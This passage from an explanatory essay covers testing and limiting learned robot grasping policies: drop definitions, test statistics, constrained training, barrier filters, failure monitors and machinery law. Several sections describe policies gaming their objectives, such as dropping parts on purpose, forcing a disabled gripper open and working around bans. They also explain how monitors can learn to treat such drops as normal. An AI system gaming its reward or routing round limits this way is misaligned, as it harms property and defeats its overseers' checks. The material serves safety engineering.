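Zhang and colleagues' definitions of accidents are useful for writing such rules, because they separate three patterns in time. Some events matter the moment they occur, such as a force above the limit. Others matter only when they add up. If $\phi_t$ is 1 whenever the robot knocks a neighbour at time $t$ and 0 otherwise, the attempt counts as unsafe when

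$$\sum_t \phi_t>\eta$$

for some tolerated number of knocks $\eta$. The remaining kind depends on order. Opening the gripper is normal, but opening it after lifting a jar and before reaching the box is a drop.

With these records one can compare checkpoints by method as well as by success. In this invented example, each checkpoint makes 300 attempts:

| Checkpoint | Successes | Direct grasp | Push first | Drop and regrasp |
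|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 270 | 255 | 30 | 15 |
| Late | 285 | 195 | 45 | 60 |

Success rises from 90% to 95% at the later checkpoint, so a team that looked only at the success rate would deploy it. But the share of attempts with a drop also rises, from 5% to 20%, which is far too large a change to be chance. If the robot handles sponges, which aren't damaged by a fall, the later checkpoint is probably still better.

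Small changes in rare behaviour are much harder to see. A team would need about 2,300 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the drop rate from 1% to 2%.

### Finding behaviour nobody listed

Testers can't write a labelling rule for behaviour they haven't imagined. A list containing only grasps and pushes, for example, would have no label for a robot that blows air at a bag. Several recent methods try to avoid needing a list by grouping similar recordings.

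In *Behavior Graphs*, Bauer, Thumm and colleagues (2026) cut each recorded attempt into short stretches and describe each stretch by the policy's internal representation of what it saw. Software groups similar stretches, and a vision-language model captions each group from sample images. In the resulting diagram, arrows lead from one behaviour to the next and finally to success or failure, and each arrow is labelled with the share of times the robot went that way. Because the diagram includes successful attempts, it could show that a robot succeeds in two quite different ways, even if nobody thought to check for this.

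In a study with three physical tasks, 16 of 18 people preferred the diagram to videos when they could choose, and participants found the work less demanding with the diagram. But they made decisions of about the same quality with either, so there's no sign yet that the diagram helped them notice more.

By default, the software removes branches with a share below 2%, which may hide rare behaviour. Each task had 60 recordings, so a path that the robot took once has a share of 1.7% and does not appear in the picture. A tester looking for rare behaviour should turn this setting off. The software also assigns every stretch of a recording to one of a fixed number of groups, so a single strange movement ends up in the group it resembles most.

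*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) describes a method that groups robot failures and keeps odd cases separate. A vision-language model explains each failure in words, a language model sorts the explanations into categories, and any that fit nowhere are marked as outliers for a person to look at. The explanations agreed with an expert's in 76% of simulated cases and 57% of physical ones. However, the method examines only failures, so it would miss a robot that succeeded after dropping a jar three times.

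The number of groups should also be read with caution. *DISEIL* (2026) sorted the failures of a simulated block-pushing task into three clear types, such as never making proper contact with the block. The paper states that three is not the true number, because the count changed from round to round.

These methods answer the objection in part. A tester no longer has to name a behaviour in advance, but the robot still has to do it during the test. If 300 trials contain no example of a rare behaviour, there is nothing to group. The sensors set another limit, since a robot that squeezes too hard still looks fine on video. (Monitors that run during use get many more attempts to work with, though by then the robot is at work.)

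### A test plan for a robot that might drop things

Suppose a grocery warehouse wants a learned robot to move items, including glass jars, from bins into boxes at 600 picks an hour. The manager will accept at most one jar falling more than 10 cm in every 1,000 picks. The numbers below are invented, but the arithmetic would be the same for a real robot.

Testers first need to define a drop. Every fall counts, even if the jar later reaches the box. A fall is a *slip* if the fingers are still closed and a *release* if the policy has opened them. Three or more falls of the same item in one attempt count as *repeated dropping*. A slip points to a weak grip, whereas repeated releases suggest that the policy has learned to let go, like the hypothetical robot that drops a metal part until it lands in a good position.

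Next, the team photographs 500 bins in the warehouse, selects some at random and rebuilds them using plastic jars with the right weight and the real labels. It then makes 300 physical picks and simulates the same scenes, mainly to find out whether the simulated and physical robots slip in the same ones. Slips that the gripper recovers from are worth counting too, because there may be too few drops to compare. If the two sets of results are uncorrelated, the simulator is still useful for finding difficult scenes, but not for estimating failure rates.

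To search for failures, the team can run 20,000 simulated picks with varying friction, weight and position, then 200 physical picks in the worst scenes. The team should add some scenes by hand that the simulation might not include, such as a wet label or a full jar among empty ones. It must leave these results out of the overall rate, but it can combine them with a count of how common such scenes are. If the robot drops 40 of the 200 jars, and scenes like these make up 0.5% of picks, they alone cause one drop per 1,000 picks. That already reaches the allowed limit, so the policy needs more training before further testing.

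Before the final test, someone groups all the recordings without a preset list of behaviours, watches the 50 most unusual attempts and 50 randomly chosen successes, and adds any new behaviour to the labels.

The final test uses a frozen policy and ordinary scenes. A rule of no drops in 3,000 picks would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. It would also reject a lot of good robots. One that drops only 1 jar in 5,000 would fail it 45% of the time. Longer tests that permit a few drops are fairer:

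| Picks | Drops allowed | Time at 600 an hour | Chance that a robot with 1 drop in 5,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 5 hours | 55% |
| 4,750 | 1 | 8 hours | 75% |
| 6,300 | 2 | 10.5 hours | 87% |
| 7,760 | 3 | 13 hours | 93% |

The team has to choose a row before testing starts. If it plans for 3,000 picks, sees a drop and then extends the test to 4,750, the robot gets two chances to pass, so the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

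I'd choose 6,300 picks, which fit into a long day. A robot that passes could still drop up to 14 jars in 24 hours of work, so the manager may want to reconsider the limit or keep glass away from the robot.

The team should run each new version of the policy through the 200 difficult scenes and 300 ordinary ones, using the same labels, so that it can compare the new version's methods with the previous version's. Because 300 picks are too few to detect a small rise in drops, the team also has to repeat the long test before the new version handles glass. The same applies to a new gripper pad or a supplier's switch to a glossier label.

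## Training choices, safety filters, monitors and standards that limit behaviour

Suppose the grocery robot from the test plan fails its final test because it often lets go of jars 25 cm above the box. A jar that falls 25 cm lands at about 2.2 metres per second, more than twice as fast as one that falls 5 cm. The team could retrain the policy, set hard limits on the arm, add a safety filter that corrects individual movements, or install a monitor that stops the robot when something looks wrong. None of these prevents every fall, partly because a jar can also slip out of closed fingers.

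### Making drops expensive

The simplest change to the training is to penalize each drop, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose, as the earlier example of the dropped metal part showed. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, had a similar problem with a simulated arm that had to lift a green block from between two red ones. They included a penalty for knocking over a red block and tried various weights for the terms of the reward, but the trained policy still knocked one over in 36% of 50 test runs. It had learned to lift the green block even when that meant incurring the penalty.

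A process reward could charge for height, for example 0.01 for every centimetre above 5 cm at which the fingers open. Letting go at 25 cm would then cost 0.20, which gives the policy a reason to lower the jar first. It gives no reason to hold the jar more firmly, because a slip costs nothing, and flinging the jar down from 5 cm is free as well. (The bonuses described earlier that leave the best method unchanged don't help here, since dropping *is* the best method under the old reward.)

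Keeping the policy close to human demonstrations works if people placed the jars gently and under the conditions the robot will face. Nakamura and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations in which a person lifted an open bag of sweets by its closed end, but they had deliberately sealed the opening from the inside so that nothing could fall out. A policy that copied these demonstrations spilled sweets from an unsealed bag in 11 of 15 runs. Similarly, if operators demonstrate the task by tossing empty plastic jars into the box, the policy will learn to toss glass ones.

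A team can also train a model by comparing successful attempts. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, checked 1,600 simulated attempts by the model π0.5 against written safety limits. They paired safe and unsafe successes that started from the same scene, and trained the model to prefer the safe one in each of 607 pairs. The share of test attempts that broke no limit rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, while task success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. A reward for success alone could not have taught this preference, because both attempts in each pair succeeded. But the method needs safe successes to learn from, so it would do little for a policy that never produces them.

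### Setting a budget instead of a price

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer decides how many violations are acceptable instead of what each one should cost:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le b$$

Here $c$ is 1 at any step where the robot does something forbidden, such as dropping a jar, and 0 otherwise. The budget $b$ is the highest average total of $c$ per attempt that the designer will accept. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) contrasts this approach with penalties and run-time filters, though the usual training method also uses a penalty. The software raises it while the policy is over budget and lowers it while the policy is under budget, so the designer doesn't have to guess the right size.

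A budget limits only the average, so a robot can meet it in different ways. In the metal part example, a budget of half a drop per part would let the robot drop every second part once and grasp it however it lands. The robot could also repeatedly drop about one part in seven until it lands in a good position, and grasp the others directly. Both policies use the whole budget and earn the same reward, so an engineer can't predict from the budget which one the robot will use.

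*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied constrained training to a vision-language-action model that controls a simulated household robot. The paper compared this training with ordinary reinforcement learning and with a version that subtracted a fixed penalty for each violation. Violations included collisions, damage to fragile items near the target, and knocking down objects close to an edge. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average number of violations per attempt, counted step by step.

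| Simulated task | No safety term | Fixed penalty | Constrained training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 | 86.5%, 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 92.8%, 0.4 |
| Find an object and pick it up | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

Constrained training produced 84% fewer violations across the three tasks than training with no safety term, and success rose slightly. The fixed penalty did not help with picking up, and it lowered success on the hardest task by 15 points. A better-chosen penalty would have done better, but Zhang and colleagues tried a range of fixed penalties, and none that met the same budget matched the success rate of constrained training.

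These results are probably too optimistic as a guide to dropping, because most of the violations seem to have been accidents. Without a safety term, attempts with many violations were also more likely to fail, so avoiding violations and completing the task went together. When the robot drops a part because dropping works, avoiding drops conflicts with completing the task. In the metal-part example, a budget of zero drops would reduce success from 95% to 40%.

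The policy also has to encounter the hazard during training. When Zhang and colleagues trained the policy in plain one-room scenes without the specially designed hazards, violations in the first task rose from 1.9 to 5.0 per attempt and success fell to 64.5%. Conditions at test time matter less, but changing the colours in the scene still raised violations in the pick-up task from 0.4 to 1.8.

In a test where the task was practically impossible, the policy without a safety term kept colliding with things and averaged 72 violations per attempt. The constrained policy averaged 2.2, because it often explored carefully for a while and then stopped moving. This may be the most useful result for predicting how a robot will handle a stuck jar. A robot that gives up on the jar needs a person's help, but it is less likely to drop it repeatedly first.

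*ShieldVLA* (2026) criticises methods that limit average violations because they often leave some violations in place or make the policy too cautious. Its method estimates which situations are still safe, and trains the policy to seek reward within that region and to recover near its edge. Across five benchmarks, it produced an average of 57% fewer violations than SafeVLA. It learns partly from a vision-language model's safety scores, so a team should first check that the model can distinguish a falling jar from one being lowered.

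### Limits that the policy cannot override

A policy trained to avoid drops may still drop something in an unfamiliar scene. Engineers therefore also set hard limits, which the robot's controller enforces regardless of the policy's output. For the jars, the most direct limit is on release height. The controller keeps the fingers closed unless the base of the jar is within 5 cm of whatever is below it.

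This would prevent every deliberate release from 25 cm, but not slips. It also requires an accurate estimate of the distance to the surface below. If the camera misjudges the position of a transparent jar by several centimetres, the robot may open its fingers too high or never let go.

Limits on force and speed affect slips, and a team has to set them together. A two-finger gripper with grip force $F$ and friction coefficient $\mu$ can hold an object of mass $m$ while accelerating it upwards at $a$ if

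$$2\mu F\ge m(g+a)$$

Holding a 500 g jar still takes 6.1 newtons of grip force if the friction coefficient is 0.4. Suppose an engineer caps the grip force at 8 newtons so that the gripper can't crush thin plastic cups. The jar will then slip whenever the arm accelerates upwards faster than 3 metres per second squared, which is quite gentle for an industrial arm. To avoid dropping jars, the engineer would also have to limit the arm's acceleration.

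Workspace limits also have side effects. They kept Google's arms from reaching small objects in the corners. Capping the gripper's height would limit how far the jars could fall, but it would also prevent the robot from reaching over the side of a tall box.

### A filter for height

A hard limit that simply stops the arm at a boundary can be abrupt, and a fast arm may not stop in time. A common type of safety filter slows the arm as it approaches the limit. Engineers write the limit as a function $h(x)$, which is positive when the situation $x$ is safe and zero at the boundary. The filter then enforces the control-barrier condition

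$$\dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha\,h(x)$$

where $u$ is the commanded movement, $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it. If the policy's command meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes the closest command that does.

Suppose the gripper must stay below 0.25 m, so that $h=0.25-z$ for a gripper at height $z$, and $\alpha$ is 2 per second. The condition then becomes

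$$\dot z\le 2\,(0.25-z)$$

The filter caps the arm's upward speed at 0.10 m/s at a height of 0.20 m and at 0.02 m/s at 0.24 m. If the arm starts at 0.20 m and the policy keeps commanding it to rise as fast as it can, its height in metres after $t$ seconds is $0.25-0.05e^{-2t}$, which approaches the 0.25 m limit without reaching it. The filter does not restrict downward movement.

The calculation assumes that the filter updates continuously. If the robot held the speed of 0.10 m/s, it would reach the limit after half a second and be 5 cm above it after a full second. Vision-language-action models often output many movements at once, so the filter needs to check each one using new measurements.

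The safety filter in *VLPSA* (2026) applies a barrier condition to the speeds of a robot's joints, and its guarantee holds only if the motor controllers follow the commanded speeds closely enough. Checking only a few points on the arm would leave the rest unprotected, so *VLPSA* adds a safety margin around a set of points to cover the arm's whole surface.

The gripper's height is only a rough guide to how far a jar would fall, because the distance depends on what is underneath. A jar carried 5 cm above a table may be 80 cm above the floor once it passes the edge. The measured margin then jumps from positive to negative in one step, and a last-moment speed limit can't prevent that. The engineer would need a separate boundary at the edge of the table.

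*VLSA* (2025) adds an explicit safety layer to an existing model without retraining it. It argues that safety learned through rewards remains a soft objective, so the robot's behaviour still depends on a network's probabilistic output. This is a good reason to use a filter, but the policy may respond badly to the filter's corrections. If people lifted jars to 40 cm in every demonstration, a policy that the filter stops at 25 cm receives images that were not in its training data, and might keep pushing against the limit. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) addresses this by training on more diverse demonstrations, so that the policy can still finish the task after a filter has changed its movements.

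### Filters for spills and toppling

There is no known simple formula for when sweets will fall out of a bag, so Nakamura and colleagues had a safety filter learn this from recordings. They first trained a world model (a learned simulator) on 1,300 recordings with an open bag of sweets. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of these, and a person picked up the bag in the other 300, spilling sweets in half of them. They labelled the images that showed a spill and trained a second network to recognise them.

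By the time a spill is visible, it is too late to prevent it. The filter therefore computes a value $V$ that looks ahead:

$$V(z)=\min\left\{\ell(z),\;\max_a V(z')\right\}$$

where $z$ is the world model's internal description of the scene, $\ell(z)$ is negative if the scene shows a failure, and $z'$ is the scene that the model predicts after movement $a$. If $V$ is negative, the robot is heading for a failure that even its best movements can't prevent. Fifteen times a second, the filter predicts the result of the policy's next movement. If the predicted value is below a small positive threshold, the filter replaces that movement with the one that it expects to be safest.

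In one simulated run with the blocks, the filter predicted at step 14 that the red blocks would fall, and at step 28 they lay on the table. Nakamura and colleagues compared this filter with one that estimates the risk of a violation and takes over when that estimate passes a threshold. Both filters corrected the policy trained with a penalty.

| Added to the penalty-trained policy | Lifted the green block safely | Knocked over a red block | Did neither |
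|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk filter, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk filter, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The stricter risk filter prevented few additional accidents and kept the robot from finishing most of its work. The latent safety filter did better on both counts. But with 50 runs each, chance alone would produce a drop from 36% to 20% about one time in ten. The latent filter also has a threshold, which a fuller comparison would have varied too.

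On the physical arm, the badly taught policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 with it. Three of those four spills were of a single sweet. The filter caused no noticeable loss with a well-taught policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

The filter also worked with bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed with two of the three kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer than the bags in its training data. With one of them, it started to intervene before the spill but couldn't prevent it. A grocery that wanted such a filter for jars would have to record some falls, perhaps with unbreakable jars of the right weight, and might need new recordings when a supplier changed the packaging.

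Gaps in the training data can also make a filter too strict. In a simpler test with a simulated car, Nakamura and colleagues excluded right turns from the world model's training data. The filter classified a collision as unavoidable whenever avoiding the obstacle required a right turn. A filter trained without examples of a robot steadying a jar against a wall might likewise stop the robot from doing so.

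### What monitors notice

A run-time monitor scores each moment of an attempt and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The robot can then stop or call a person. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful attempts. Its scores measure how unusual the robot's situation or planned movements are. *SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor for vision-language-action models that learns from both successes and failures. It uses the model's internal activity, which tends to be similar during failures, even on different tasks.

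Both set the alarm threshold using a method called conformal prediction. The software records the scores of some successful attempts and sets a limit above them that changes over the course of an attempt. If new attempts resemble the recorded ones, the chance of a false alarm during a successful attempt is at most a level the user picks.

| | FAIL-Detect | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on physical arms, using the best score for each case | On new simulated tasks, a failure scores above a success 78% of the time |
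| False alarms | Limited by the user's setting in familiar scenes; sometimes almost every success in unfamiliar ones | Limited by the user's setting if new tasks resemble the recorded ones |
| Timing of alarms | Often at the moment of a slip or drop; on average, before a successful attempt would have ended | Often early in a failing attempt, and possibly before a person would call it a failure |

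Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures the monitor catches and the share of successes it doesn't flag. If both shares were 76%, a robot that made 600 picks an hour with 6 failures would get four or five correct alarms and more than 140 false ones. The user can set a lower false-alarm rate, but even 5% would stop this robot about 30 times an hour, and one stop an hour is often too many for a warehouse. Limiting false alarms to one an hour would require roughly 600 recordings of successful picks just to set the threshold, and the monitor would then miss more real failures.

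Monitors are more useful against repeated dropping than against single drops, because an alarm that comes as a jar leaves the robot's fingers is too late to save it but can prevent a second drop. The monitor FAIL-Detect raised its alarm at that point when a simulated gripper lost a square part and when two arms dropped a hammer. It needs about 0.04 seconds to compute its best score, compared with 1.45 seconds for an earlier method, while a jar falls 25 cm in 0.23 seconds.

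Fan and colleagues found that in simulation, excessive contact forces typically lasted only one to four control steps and built up with little warning, while an object that tilted too far usually stayed tilted for dozens of steps. A monitor therefore has a reasonable chance of detecting a tilting jar before its contents spill, but little chance of anticipating a hard knock.

### When the robot succeeds in the wrong way

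Neither monitor checks specifically for unwanted methods. SAFE's training labels show only whether each recorded attempt succeeded. If the robot drops a jar into the box and the jar doesn't break, the attempt counts as a success. Training then lowers the scores for everything that happened in that attempt, so the monitor would learn to treat the drop as normal.

FAIL-Detect might flag the drop as unusual, but only if drops were rare in its data. If a tenth of the successful attempts used to set the threshold contained a drop, the threshold would probably rise enough to let drops pass. FAIL-Detect also flags behaviour that nobody minds. When Xu and colleagues tested a robot on towels in unfamiliar conditions, its successful attempts were often slow or jerky and scored worse than ordinary ones. They suggest that some of these should perhaps count as failures, though the customer should decide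 that.

SAFE could be remedied with fairly little effort. Its training needs only one label per attempt, so a team could mark every attempt with a drop of more than 10 cm as a failure, whether or not the jar ended up in the box. The team would have to test whether the model's internal activity distinguishes a drop from a gentle release.

For a behaviour the team already knows about, a simple counter may work better. Software can compare the jar's height with the state of the gripper, log each fall, and stop the robot after the same jar falls twice. The counter would miss everything else, so it makes sense to run it alongside a monitor for unusual behaviour.

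### What the standards and the law require

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots, and ISO published revised versions of both parts in 2025. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the robot itself as an incomplete machine. It excludes consumer products, medical robots and service robots in places open to the public. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), covers the finished application, from design and installation to disposal.

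RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) reports that the revision mainly makes functional safety requirements more explicit. Functional safety means that protective functions, such as an emergency stop, work when someone needs them. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* gives the example of a new requirement on lifting capability, which concerns the forces on the arm when it lifts and moves a part. This requirement would help with a jar that is too heavy for the robot, but it has little bearing on a policy that opens the fingers too early, and a jar that breaks inside a fenced cell may endanger nobody.

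The European Union's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to a document on the Northern Ireland Assembly's website. Robot manufacturers will have to meet the regulation's general health and safety requirements whether or not their robots use machine learning.

The regulation also has stricter rules for some machines that learn. The certification company Nemko describes two new high-risk categories: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and machinery with built-in AI systems that perform safety functions. Manufacturers can't certify products in these categories without an assessment by an independent body.

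A grasping policy that the manufacturer freezes before sale probably falls outside both categories, mainly because picking things up isn't a safety function. A frozen policy also doesn't evolve in the ordinary sense of the word, but this reason is weaker because "self-evolving" could also mean that the behaviour originally came from learning rather than from a programmer. Nemko adds to this doubt by also stating, more broadly, that a machine is high-risk whenever an AI system performs a safety function in it.

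Under the second reading, a learned filter that prevents a robot from hitting people could need an independent assessment even when the policy it corrects does not, because the filter clearly performs a safety function. A manufacturer might therefore prefer a barrier formula to a learned filter. This would be reasonable for a height limit, but it wouldn't help with spills because nobody has a formula for them.

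The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment from July 2026, takes machinery out of most of the AI Act. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers will then find the main technical rules for AI safety functions in the Machinery Regulation, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's articles on keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. These may be the most useful requirements for learned robots, since rare behaviour often appears only in use.

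The amendment also redefines "safety component" for the AI Act. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks. According to the explanatory text, AI that only automates a task or improves performance has no such purpose, which seems to exclude a grasping policy. But a component also qualifies if its "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people or property, so a policy that makes a robot drop glass jars near people could qualify. It is unclear whether dropping a jar would count as a malfunction if the policy learned to drop jars because doing so worked.

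### Limit the method or the consequences?

Engineers disagree about whether these controls should limit a robot's methods or their consequences. One rule might forbid the robot to open its fingers when they are more than 5 cm above a surface, or to touch anything except its target. Another might allow any method as long as nothing breaks, spills or falls over.

An engineer can check a rule that limits behaviour without knowing much physics. If the fingers can't open when they are more than 5 cm above the surface, nobody has to predict how each kind of jar will land. But such rules also exclude useful solutions. A ban on touching neighbouring objects would stop a robot from nudging them aside to reach a buried one. A ban on letting go in mid-air would stop it from repeatedly dropping a metal part until it lands in a good position, which may be a sensible method.

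In their block experiment, Nakamura and colleagues let the robot touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as they didn't fall. Limiting only the consequences left the robot more methods to choose from, but the filter needed a model that could predict a fall, and it failed when the physics of the bag changed.

Writing rules about consequences also takes some foresight. Fan and colleagues limited the tilt of a carried object to 15 degrees, then had to make an exception for tasks such as putting a bottle in a wine rack. In their tests of kitchen tasks, between 38% and 56% of each model's successes broke at least one limit. When the task was to move an object from a drawer to the counter, every success by every model broke at least one. Either all the models handled that task badly or the limits were unsuitable for it, and it's impossible to tell which from these figures alone.

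Banning one method can also lead a policy to find another with the same effect. The clearest case is the simulated arm described earlier that forced its disabled gripper open. Something similar could happen with the metal part if the controller kept the fingers from opening in mid-air but the policy could still relax its grip. If the part then slid out 80% of the time, repeated dropping would still be worth 0.74, compared with 0.40 for a direct grasp. Training would favour the new method almost as strongly as the old one, and someone checking a log of open-finger releases would wrongly conclude that the problem had gone away.

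A policy can learn to work around a limit only if it trains with the limit in place. Adding the limit after training and leaving the policy frozen avoids learned workarounds, but the policy may get stuck more often because it never learned to work within the limit. Retraining with the limit should make the robot more capable again, but requires another round of tests.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the robot can predict or detect a bad consequence in time to prevent it. It usually can't with a glass jar, because the fall takes a quarter of a second. The damage is also permanent, so a rule about release height is worth the lost flexibility. For sponges, the team could drop that rule and count how many end up outside the box.
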